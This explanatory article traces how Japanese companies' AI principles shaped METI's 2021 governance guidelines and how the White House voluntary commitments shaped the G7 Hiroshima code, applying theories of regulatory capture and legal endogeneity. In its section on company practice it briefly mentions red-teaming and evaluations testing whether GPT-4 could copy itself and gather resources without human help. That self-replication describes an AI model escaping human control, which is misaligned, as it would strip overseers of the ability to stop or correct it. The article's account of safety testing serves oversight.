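# How company AI governance shapes voluntary national AI rules: Japan and the G7 Hiroshima Process

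## Self-regulation, soft law, co-regulation and capture

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) began writing rules for themselves before most governments had written any. A technology firm might publish AI principles, appoint a committee to review sensitive projects and require its engineers to test a system for bias or security flaws before release. A firm's company governance framework is the set of principles, committees, checks and procedures it adopts on its own to manage its AI.

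Governments acted later and took different approaches. The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Japan chose guidance, and in April 2024 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issued AI Guidelines for Business, which carry no penalties. In November 2026, however, a government panel outlined an amendment that would add orders and penalties to the voluntary system. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks called the Hiroshima Process.

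Officials who write voluntary rules tend to draw on what companies already do. This is practical, but it also lets companies influence the standard by which the public will judge them. The same problem arose with railways, airlines and large employers long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from research on those industries.

### Four kinds of rule

Three facts place a rule on a scale from private to public: who writes it, who checks it, and what follows a breach.

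| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | A firm or its trade association | The same firm or association | Damage to reputation, perhaps a sanction from the association | The American film industry's own age ratings |
| Soft law | A public body | Often nobody; sometimes the public body publishes progress | No legal penalty | British government targets for salt in bread |
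| Co-regulation | Firms write the detail, the state sets the goals | An industry body, with the state behind it | An industry ruling, then possibly a legal penalty | Rules for British television advertisements |
| Binding law | A legislature, or a ministry acting under its authority | Inspectors and courts | Fines, orders or closure | Hygiene rules for restaurant kitchens |

Soft law is official rules or guidance that carry no legal penalty for ignoring them. For example, a baker who exceeds a government salt target breaks no law. In co-regulation, firms write or run the detailed rules, and the state sets goals, checks results or holds penalties in reserve. The British advertising industry, for instance, writes the code for television advertisements and an industry-funded body rules on complaints, but the state regulator, Ofcom, can fine a broadcaster that keeps defying those rulings.

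Comply or explain falls between soft law and binding law. The provisions are not binding, but a firm that departs from one must publicly explain why. Britain's code for listed companies, for example, recommends that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company may combine the jobs if it gives its shareholders a reason, and investors decide whether that reason is good enough.

These categories overlap, because a rule that carries no penalty of its own can still have legal or commercial consequences. A company that breaks its own advertised principles may face a legal claim for misleading its customers. A ministry can make voluntary guidance a condition of public contracts, and a judge may treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

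### Why governments want companies' help

Companies hold knowledge that the state lacks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security weaknesses, hardening a model against prompts that defeat its safeguards, and monitoring use for illicit requests.

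AI also changes faster than legislatures can act. Several AI laws and proposals apply only to models above a technical threshold. Ball points out that many of these thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but got much of their ability from additional training after the main training run.

Staffing is another constraint. The US workplace safety agency had only a "tiny band" of inspectors, according to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), and its staff was cut severely in the 1980s. A state that struggles to inspect factories will have the same difficulty with AI laboratories.

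Even under binding law, somebody has to turn legal phrases into tests that engineers can run. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a sociological analysis of the EU's AI Act, describes how uncertainty about how to do this leads developers, auditors and officials to negotiate over what the abstract requirements mean. Companies with technical staff to spare are well placed in such a negotiation.

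A government that depends on firms to say what is feasible cannot easily tell when they understate it. In the bargain Ball proposes, private bodies would certify frontier developers that chose to take part, and the government would authorise and oversee those bodies. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This is co-regulation, and the public would give up some of its right to sue in exchange for it. Competing certifiers might also win business by being lenient, a "race to the bottom" that Ball anticipates and tries to prevent.

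### Light measures with heavier ones behind them

Ayres, a legal scholar, and Braithwaite, a criminologist, wanted to end what they saw as a stale quarrel between supporters of strict regulation and of deregulation. Their best-known device is the enforcement pyramid. Its base consists of cheap, gentle measures such as advice and persuasion. Warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence come higher up, and the regulator uses each measure less often than the one below it. A regulator starts at the base, moves up when a firm does not cooperate, and moves back down when it does.

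Braithwaite (2007) observes in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that taxpayers know the authority has coercive powers but generally comply after persuasion and education. These gentler methods work because the authority can resort to coercion. Ayres and Braithwaite go further and argue that the tougher the sanctions an agency can use, the less often it will need them.

They describe a second pyramid, of regulatory strategies, in which self-regulation is the least coercive. The next step up is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to. Many later co-regulation schemes resemble it.

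A purely voluntary AI code has no legal sanctions behind it, but a government can still threaten to legislate, and that threat seems to influence companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that many studies found companies formalising their procedures before any enforcement began because they expected regulation. The effect presumably weakens if companies stop believing that a law will come.

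Voluntary phases sometimes end abruptly. The American workplace safety agency experimented with self-regulation between 1982 and 1984. Ayres and Braithwaite record that it imposed no penalties above $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second, 14 of which exceeded $1 million.

Officials who cooperate closely with an industry may come to serve it. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives citizens' groups a place alongside the regulator and the firms. Braithwaite warns in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. He also acknowledges that poorer countries struggle to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations, and suggests that they enlist outside allies. Some governments may be in a similar position with the largest AI developers.

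### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The modern theory starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. He rejected the usual assumption that governments regulate to protect the public, and argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

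The state can compel people, which no private firm can. Stigler described four ways an industry may use that power. The industry may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products, or fixed prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

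Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The pattern fits his theory, but he included road quality because the public would worry about damage to its highways, so his model also allows the public interest to influence regulation.

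Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their study of its influence, but the idea became almost inseparable from his name. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture wherever an industry benefits from a rule. Almost every rule benefits someone, so such a benefit is not enough to show capture.

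In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because he expected it to "take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Writers on regulatory capture have often quoted his letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted they would.

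### A three-part test

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. A stated view of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

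Influence alone is therefore not capture. Suppose a ministry plans to require outside testing of powerful AI models, and it corrects an error in the proposed method after companies point it out. The companies influenced the rule and benefited from the change, but nobody lost protection. If the companies instead lobby against outside testing altogether, and the ministry drops the requirement without a good public reason, the case meets all three conditions, assuming outside testing served the public.

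The third condition is the hardest to prove. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find that evidence of industry action and intent is hard to find. They accept that a test this strict may miss real cases, and prefer that to finding capture where there is none.

The first condition is hard to apply to voluntary rules for a different reason. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Carpenter proposed the aims that a legislature has written into statute as one workable measure of the public interest. Guidance often has no statute behind it, so an analyst has to use something weaker, such as the government's stated aims, an earlier draft or the objections of people outside the industry.

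Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Critics of a voluntary AI regime usually suspect this form, believing that companies worked to keep the regime voluntary. The older form Stigler described is also possible, if an official standard copies procedures that large firms already have and small rivals cannot afford.

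A reply to Stigler that ProMarket published for his article's fiftieth anniversary argues that his rule is wrong because regulators nearly always care whether a measure will have good consequences. But where they get their beliefs about those consequences still matters, and in AI much of the information comes from the companies. Carpenter and Moss discuss a related possibility, cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's way of thinking without noticing. They require the same proof as for other kinds of capture, namely that the public was harmed and that firms deliberately tried to bring this about.

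### When company procedures become the legal standard

Company practice can reshape a rule even without lobbying. In a process called legal endogeneity, regulators and courts come to judge compliance by the practices that firms themselves adopted to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory with several co-authors, including in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, a 1999 article on grievance procedures.

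Her main example is workplace equality in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left much unclear about how to comply. Employers responded by setting up visible structures: equal opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and formal grievance procedures. These spread from firm to firm until they seemed normal. Lawyers told clients that the structures would protect them in court, then made the same argument to judges, many of whom had led or represented large organisations. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

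*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Such deference increased over the period, and it was most likely when the employee had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. The second condition is relevant to AI because outsiders can rarely see how a company tests its models.

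*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to such structures without examining whether they worked. Less discrimination by these employers may not explain the difference, because earlier research the paper reviews found that many common measures, including diversity training, did little for women and minorities. Measures with concrete goals and outside accountability did better. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, argues that company-made compliance is not always bad for equality.

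Conditions in AI governance are similar. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics inside technology companies. They had built review processes and documentation, but they had little authority over products and often changed little about what the company released. They had the most success when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that a company's governance framework can have little effect on its products, and a ministry that copies the framework's paperwork may copy that weakness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* uses the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a regulator without materially changing practice or risk.

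Unlike capture, legal endogeneity requires no intent, so an AI rule could pass the three-part test and still rest on procedures that protect companies better than they protect the public.

### Five questions to ask of a voluntary AI rule

1. **What did firms already do?** Borrowing is impossible to establish without a dated record of company practice from before the official text.
2. **How did it reach the official text?** Company staff may sit on the drafting committee, answer a public consultation or supply case studies. Each route leaves different evidence of action and intent.
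3. **What did the government add or leave out?** A ministry that adds duties which companies had not taken on has done more than copy. Where a duty disappears between drafts, the reason for its removal matters.
4. **Who else took part?** Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism requires outsiders with a real role, such as consumer groups, unions or independent researchers.
5. **What happens to a firm that does not comply?** The answer may be a fine, a lost contract, a public explanation, or nothing at all.

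## Japanese companies' AI principles and the 2021 METI governance guidelines

Japanese ministries have long steered companies through administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which officials ask or advise a firm to do something without issuing a legal order. METI's predecessor used it after the war to coordinate steel output and investment, often through trade associations, which relayed the ministry's requests to their members and the members' objections to the ministry. Firms usually complied, partly because the same ministry controlled things they needed. When Sumitomo Metal refused to cut its steel output in 1965, the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal. Since 1994 the Administrative Procedure Act has forbidden officials to punish a firm for declining such a request. The term strictly covers only requests to particular firms, not guidelines published for everyone,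 but ministries prepare those guidelines through the same contacts.

### The Social Principles of 2019

On 29 March 2019 a cabinet-level council adopted the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The seven principles are human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. They have no legal force. The council also expected companies that develop AI or provide AI services to write and follow their own principles. In a later report, MIC explained that public anxiety might hold back the use of AI and that company principles could help build trust.

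Some companies were already setting their own AI principles. Fujitsu, an IT group, announced its principles on 13 March, 16 days before the council's decision. NEC, an electronics and IT group, announced its own on 2 April, four days after the decision, but had set up the division responsible for them the previous October. In slides for a METI meeting, Tokushima (2022), of NEC's digital trust department, listed the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, a separate Cabinet Office body, among the government bodies with which NEC cooperated.

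The companies also had earlier work to draw on. MIC had circulated draft guidelines for AI research and development in July 2017, before any of the five programmes below existed.

### Five company programmes

An appendix to the 2025 edition of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which MIC and METI first issued in 2024, has short columns on individual companies. Five of the columns describe quite different programmes.

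According to NEC's press release (NEC, 2019), the company's new digital trust division drafted its AI principles with other divisions, such as technology, risk management and marketing, and with outsiders. The seven headings are fairness, privacy, transparency, responsibility to explain, proper utilisation, talent development and dialogue with stakeholders. NEC then wrote companywide rules, manuals and check sheets. Staff assess the risks of an AI project at each phase, starting with planning and proposal. The chief digital officer is responsible for AI governance, and a Digital Trust Advisory Council of outside experts gives advice.

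In 2018 Fujitsu joined AI4People, a European forum that had proposed five principles for AI. Four came from medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just), and the forum added a fifth, that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and who answers for it. Fujitsu drew on these principles for its AI Commitment of March 2019, which includes promises to support people's own decisions and to be transparent. An outside committee with experts in AI, law, medicine, ecology and consumer affairs reviews the company's work. The president attends as an observer, and the board receives the committee's proposals. Fujitsu also requires an ethics review for all the group's business negotiations involving AI.

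**Panasonic.** The electronics manufacturer set up an AI ethics committee and internal principles in 2019, then extended both to the whole group in 2022. With dozens of product lines to cover, it automated the checks:

1. A development team enters details of its product, such as the AI technology and the scale of the business.
2. The software generates a checklist suited to that product.
3. The team checks its own work, with explanations and suggested remedies for each item.
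4. If the risk looks particularly high, the team notifies the ethics committee, which reviews the project.

The aim is to find ethical risks without overloading staff or impeding innovation. The weak point is that the developers' own answers determine which questions they get and whether the committee looks at the project.

Toshiba's 2022 AI Governance Statement has seven headings, including human dignity, safety and fairness. Toshiba also prepares "quality cards" for customers, which is more unusual. The first card describes the data used in training and the kinds of data left out. The second gives the model's test results, its strengths and weaknesses, and the conditions under which nobody has verified it. The third covers the expected performance of the finished system. A factory buying an inspection system could learn from the cards, for example, that Toshiba had never tested it in poor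 light.

ABEJA, a start-up of about 100 people, builds AI systems for other companies. In 2019 it formed a panel of outside experts called Ethical Approach to AI. A staff member with legal and ethical training screens every project while reviewing its non-disclosure agreement or development contract, and refers the hardest cases to the panel for advice. ABEJA's policy for contract work emphasised dialogue with customers rather than fairness and transparency, because the company thought the right values depended on the customer's industry. ABEJA also emphasised privacy for its facial recognition services. It sells advice on AI ethics too, and says its reputation in the field has won it customers.

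These columns are largely the companies' own accounts. NEC's column, for instance, describes principles meant to guide "our employees", and almost the same sentence appears in *AI and Human Rights*, a chapter of NEC's sustainability reporting. None of the five columns gives the number of projects that a review changed or stopped, so they are good evidence that the procedures exist but weak evidence that the procedures work.

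Companies can also use their principles to answer criticism. In July 2022 campaigners criticised NEC's contribution to HART, a biometric database for the US Department of Homeland Security. NEC (2022) began its published reply by citing its AI and human rights principles. The government's column on NEC does not mention the dispute.

### METI's governance guidelines

AI principles set out what a company should value, but most include little practical guidance for its staff. METI addressed this problem in *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*, released on 9 July 2021. After a public consultation, it issued a revised version (1.1) on 28 January 2022.

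The guidelines consist of 21 "action targets" arranged in a cycle. METI calls the approach agile governance, meaning that a company keeps revising its rules and controls as technology and public attitudes change.

| Stage | Targets | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of conditions and risks | 3 | Study the good and bad effects of its AI, what the public will accept, and its own level of skill |
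| Goal setting | 1 | Consider adopting an AI policy |
| System design | 11 | Look for gaps between its goals and its systems, train staff, share information with business partners, prepare for incidents |
| Operation | 3 | Keep records, be ready to explain them, consider publishing information |
| Evaluation | 2 | Have independent people check the arrangements, consider asking outsiders for their views |
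| Renewed analysis | 1 | Return to the first stage |

Suppose a bank following the METI guidelines wants software to score loan applications. It first looks up incidents at other lenders, finds out what customers would accept, and checks whether its staff know enough to run the system. It then sets a goal, such as equal treatment of men and women, though METI also allows a company to adopt the Social Principles as they stand. During design, a team that includes somebody from outside the project chooses a measure of fairness and an acceptable range, and compares the software's results with it. If the results fall outside the range, the team judges how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how often. If the team finds this unacceptable, it reconsiders the design. Once the system is running, staff record its results. Auditors who did not design these arrangements then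 check that they work, and the bank repeats the process.

METI leaves most of the decisions in this cycle to the company. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the worked examples for each target are optional. METI also says it would be inappropriate to stop developing or providing AI simply because a gap had been found. Four targets resemble a comply-or-explain approach. A company that does not assess its skills, set goals, disclose its arrangements or seek outside opinions should be prepared to give its reasons, though no official or investor is responsible for asking for them.

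METI warns in one sentence of the guidelines that setting up the recommended structures does not necessarily mean a company has complied with the law. This guards against the tendency of courts, described in the previous section, to treat a company's procedures as proof of compliance. It is unclear whether a Japanese judge would give the warning any weight.

### Who helped to write them

METI officials developed the guidelines with an expert group of 19. METI's published member list shows eight people from business, including NTT Data, Microsoft Japan, Panasonic, the insurer Tokio Marine and the audit firm PwC Aarata. The others were five academics, two researchers from a national research institute, two practising lawyers and two people from consumer organisations. Business held the most seats but not a majority, and no trade union was represented.

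The consumer organisations had a smaller role in the detailed work. A separate working group handled the text of the guidelines. Its six members were a law professor, three practising lawyers, a PwC partner and a senior manager from NEC. METI brought in ten more people for a wider preliminary consultation, seven from companies, including Sony and Fujitsu, and three from the research institute. Officials also interviewed 21 organisations, nearly all of them companies or industry bodies. METI notes that the people who gave this extra support took no part in finalising the text. Judged by Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, consumers were represented in the main group but not in the working group.

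The guidelines' bibliography also lists the AI principles of NEC, Fujitsu, Sony and Hitachi, along with a strategy paper by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. It includes official documents from the European Union, the United States and Singapore. METI intended the guidelines as "guidelines of guidelines", a digest of existing material from Japan and abroad.

Some of the examples in METI's guidelines appear to be based on real companies. In one, a firm invites experts in AI, law, the environment and consumer issues onto a committee to learn how society sees it. In another, a firm reports outside experts' views directly to its board. Both closely match Fujitsu's committee, and METI had interviewed Fujitsu. However, METI presents the examples as hypothetical, and other companies may have had similar arrangements.

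None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The records show that companies had influence, but they don't show an earlier, stricter draft that companies weakened. METI also asked for things that the short lists of values published in 2019 did not cover, including checks by people independent of the system's design, information from companies that supply training data, and plans for handling incidents.

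### NEC's programme goes to METI and comes back

NEC's case is the best documented, because its staff appear at almost every stage.

One company published its AI principles in April 2019 and built procedures around them. In 2021 METI cited the principles, interviewed the company and gave one of its managers a seat on the working group. For *Examples of AI governance initiatives* (2021), MIC also interviewed eight firms, including NEC, Fujitsu and Sony, about their committees, training and product reviews.

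METI's guidelines then influenced company governance in turn. NEC took METI's 21 targets, which had no grades, and defined five levels of maturity for each one. For example, a company with no independent checks would presumably score low on that target, and one with regular outside audits would score high. NEC scores itself on the resulting grid to see where its governance is weak, choose what to do next and track progress.

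In December 2022 Tokushima presented the programme at METI. When METI and MIC wrote their 2024 guidance, they kept the cycle and turned the action targets into "behavioral goals". An NEC manager had helped to prepare these goals, and the guidance includes a column on NEC that describes how well organised the company was in applying the earlier targets.

This is close to legal endogeneity, except that no regulator or court treats NEC's procedures as sufficient. A column in a voluntary appendix does not go that far. But a small supplier that wants to look responsible now has an official example of what responsible companies do, with a chief digital officer, an advisory council and several layers of documents. METI did try to scale its advice down, and its examples include a small developer whose chief technology officer reviews every project.

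### Which way influence ran

Not every company had the role NEC did in the process. The dates show which companies' programmes came before METI's text and which built on it.

| Company | Start of its own programme | Part in METI's 2021–22 guidelines | Later use of government texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | March 2019 | METI cited its principles and interviewed it; a research manager joined the preliminary consultation | Used METI, MIC and Cabinet Office guidelines, with foreign ones, for its ethics impact assessment |
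| NEC | April 2019 | METI cited its principles and interviewed it; a manager joined the working group | Scores itself against the 21 targets |
| Panasonic | 2019 | An engineer sat on the expert group; METI interviewed the company | Drew on METI's text for its first checklist, in use from 2022 |
| ABEJA | 2019 | None recorded | Consults the 2024 guidance from time to time |
| Toshiba | 2022 | None recorded | Built its governance with reference to METI's text |

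Toshiba is the clearest case of government influencing a company. It does not appear among METI's members, consultees or interviewees, and its statement came after the final text. Panasonic's case is mixed because its committee and principles predate METI's guidelines, while its checklist came later and drew on a text that one of its engineers had helped to shape.

Fujitsu, NEC and ABEJA started their programmes two years before METI issued its guidelines, which then gave some of their practice a common structure that other companies could use. MIC's overview of the 2024 guidance describes the columns on eight companies and one local government as initiatives "based on" METI's guidelines, but that cannot be right for the origins of these three programmes.

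ABEJA does not fit either pattern neatly. It had no recorded role in 2021, but one of its lawyers is on METI's member list for the working group that prepared the 2024 guidance. The company therefore had a part in drafting the document in which it appears first among the model columns.

### JEITA's catalogue

Trade associations still pass material between ministries and companies, as they did in the era of administrative guidance. The most active on AI governance is the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), whose members include all the larger companies above.

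JEITA publishes a catalogue of its members' AI principles. The English edition, JEITA (2022), covers ten firms: OKI, JVCKenwood, Sony, Toshiba, Microsoft, Panasonic, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Ricoh. *Members' initiatives on AI ethics* (JEITA, 2026) adds NEC, which, according to its entry, adopted METI's agile governance. Each entry has a note on where AI ethics sits in the company's management, a summary, and links to the principles. The catalogue is useful as a dated record of what companies promised, but companies do not have to report breaches or results in it.

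The companies' entries also resemble one another. In the Japanese text, Sony, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric have an identically worded heading about developing AI and training people, and JVCKenwood's differs by one particle. The government's Social Principles have only a broader heading on education and literacy. Sony had its guidelines by March 2019 and Toshiba wrote its statement in 2022, so the wording probably spread from company to company, much as grievance procedures did among the American employers that Edelman studied.

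JEITA also takes part in rule-making, and has commented on the first version of METI's guidelines and on the European Union's AI proposals. In an action declaration first issued in December 2023, JEITA (2023) committed itself and its members to contributing to rule-making, including through members' help in preparing the AI Guidelines for Business. That commitment was already in the February 2024 version, two months before the ministries published the final guidance. The declaration's annex lists the government's guidelines by subject for members to consult.

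## From the White House commitments to the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI developers. On 30 October G7 leaders published a code of conduct that shares whole phrases with the commitments. The practices of a few American companies had reached an international text in little more than three months, while Japanese companies' AI principles took about two years to reach METI's guidelines.

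### What the companies were already doing

By the summer of 2023 the leading American developers already had some version of most of the practices they were about to promise. The best established was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful, as an attacker would. Anthropic published a collection of nearly 39,000 such attempts in 2022. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

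OpenAI reported this work in a "system card", a public document on the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. The format grew out of model cards, which a team of mostly Google researchers proposed in 2019 as short statements of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Each developer decided what to include. OpenAI gave no details of the training data in its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety.

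Work on watermarks was less advanced, and no company had a dependable method for text. OpenAI put a strip of coloured squares in the corner of images generated by DALL-E 2, but anyone could crop it out. Microsoft had co-founded a coalition in 2021 to attach secure records of origin to media files, and in May 2023 Google promised to mark the images its models produced.

Software companies had also long run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 but excluded reports of harmful answers from its models.

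### The eight commitments

In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. In July those four signed the commitments together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

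The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all the commitments under three headings. For safety, the companies promised to red-team major new models, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. For trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

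The White House commitments follow company practice closely. They list five subjects for red-teaming: chemical, biological and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; interaction with other systems; self-replication; and social harms such as bias. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had already covered all five. The commitments are narrow where companies had no working method, so the one on watermarks leaves out text. The bounty commitment goes further than OpenAI's bug bounty programme because it mentions unsafe behaviour, but a company could also meet it by adding AI systems to its ordinary bug bounty programme. None of the eight commitments requires a company to disclose its training data.

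Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than anything on the market in July 2023, which excludes GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The companies meant to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described the list as only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Companies have since kept the promises unevenly.

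### From the Hiroshima summit to the October code

The plan for an international code is older than the White House announcement. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of ministerial talks on subjects such as intellectual property and disinformation. They accepted that members' approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", according to Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced that the EU and the United States would write a voluntary code and jointly propose it to the G7 (Inside Privacy, 2023).

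After July, the United States had a finished text to offer. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote that they would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". The White House had already consulted the other six G7 governments and 14 more countries about the plan.

Officials of the member governments and the EU negotiated in a working group. Yoichi Iida of MIC chaired the group and also headed the digital policy committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to his *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024). The OECD, a policy forum of mostly rich democracies, prepared the background paper. Its secretariat sent G7 members a questionnaire and wrote up the answers over the summer as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative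 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The governments' main worries included transparency, disinformation, privacy and intellectual property.

In a statement on 7 September, the G7 digital ministers listed ten possible principles for developers (G7, 2023). Eight correspond to the White House commitments, which were then less than seven weeks old. The other two concern governance policies and technical standards. By early October negotiators had added an eleventh principle, on training data. On 9 October G7 representatives met informally during a United Nations internet forum in Kyoto and agreed on a draft for public comment.

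The consultations were short. The European Commission opened a one-week survey on 13 October, and American organisations wrote to the Departments of State and Commerce. Japan took comments from 24 October to 5 November (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, 2023), closing its consultation six days after the leaders published the final texts. According to a MIC briefing from that November, officials planned to use the Japanese comments for a later set of principles covering all AI actors. The consultations covered only eleven brief principles, and the code's detailed instructions, which contain most of the matching language, came out with the final text.

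The G7 governments disagreed about oversight. Deutsch and Nardelli (2023), in *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits*, cited unnamed people close to the talks and reported that the United States was pushing the other members to adopt its company commitments and opposed any oversight. The EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code. It could accept a voluntary text because it was about to finish its own AI Act, and the Commission presented the code as a complement to that law. Japan, which chaired the G7, had no AI law and, like the United States, preferred a hands-off approach.

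The G7 members postponed the dispute by promising to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" later with the OECD and others, and by leaving each jurisdiction free to apply the code in its own way. The promise led to the OECD reporting framework of 2025. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), published on 30 October, the leaders called on developers to commit to the code. On 1 December, ministers completed a wider policy framework that combines the code with the OECD report, joint projects and twelve principles for all AI actors. Only the twelfth, on responsible use, is absent from the code.

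### The two texts side by side

All eight commitments reappear in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Every phrase in the third column of this table appears word for word in both documents.

| White House commitment | G7 action | Words in both texts | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 | "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications" | Added disinformation, threats to democratic values, and accidents that could spread through a city |
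| 2. Sharing information | 4 | "develop, advance, and adopt" | Added incident reporting, and asked companies to report relevant information to the public |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 6 | "a robust insider threat detection program" | Added algorithms, servers, datasets and physical security |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | 2 | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Only encouraged companies to consider rewards, but added monitoring for misuse after release |
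| 5. Marking AI content | 7 | "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | Covered all content, including text, but only where technically feasible |
| 6. Public reports | 3 | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Added risks to human rights, and asked for up-to-date reports |
| 7. Research on social harms | 8 | "proactively manage the risks of" | Added environmental effects and disinformation |
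| 8. AI for major problems | 9 | "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of" | Named global health and education in place of cancer and cyber threats |

Actions 5, 10 and 11 have no commitment of their own on the White House list, though they are not equally new.

Under action 5, organisations should publish governance and risk management policies, update them regularly and train staff in them. The nearest American equivalent was a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. METI had recommended much of what is in action 5 in 2021, and NEC and Fujitsu were doing it, so Japan may have supplied the idea, but the same advice appears in other official guidance, including the voluntary risk management framework issued by the US standards agency, NIST, in January 2023.

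Action 10, on technical standards, only partly adds to the White House commitments. The American companies had already agreed to adopt shared standards and to work with standards bodies on watermarks. The G7 asked for international standards, a goal its leaders had supported at Hiroshima.

Action 11 of the G7 code is the clearest addition to the White House commitments. In the White House text, intellectual property means the companies' own, above all their model weights. The G7 code also encourages developers to respect other people's copyright in the material they use. It suggests privacy-preserving training methods and tests to stop models revealing confidential data. Governments had put intellectual property on the agenda at Hiroshima two months before the companies signed the White House commitments.

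### What the shared wording proves

The longest match, in the passage on cyberattacks, is 27 consecutive words, and another, on insider threats, is 20. The code also contains wording left over from a text written for signatories. Part of its first action applies to "organizations making these commitments", although the G7 was making a request and no organisation had committed to anything.

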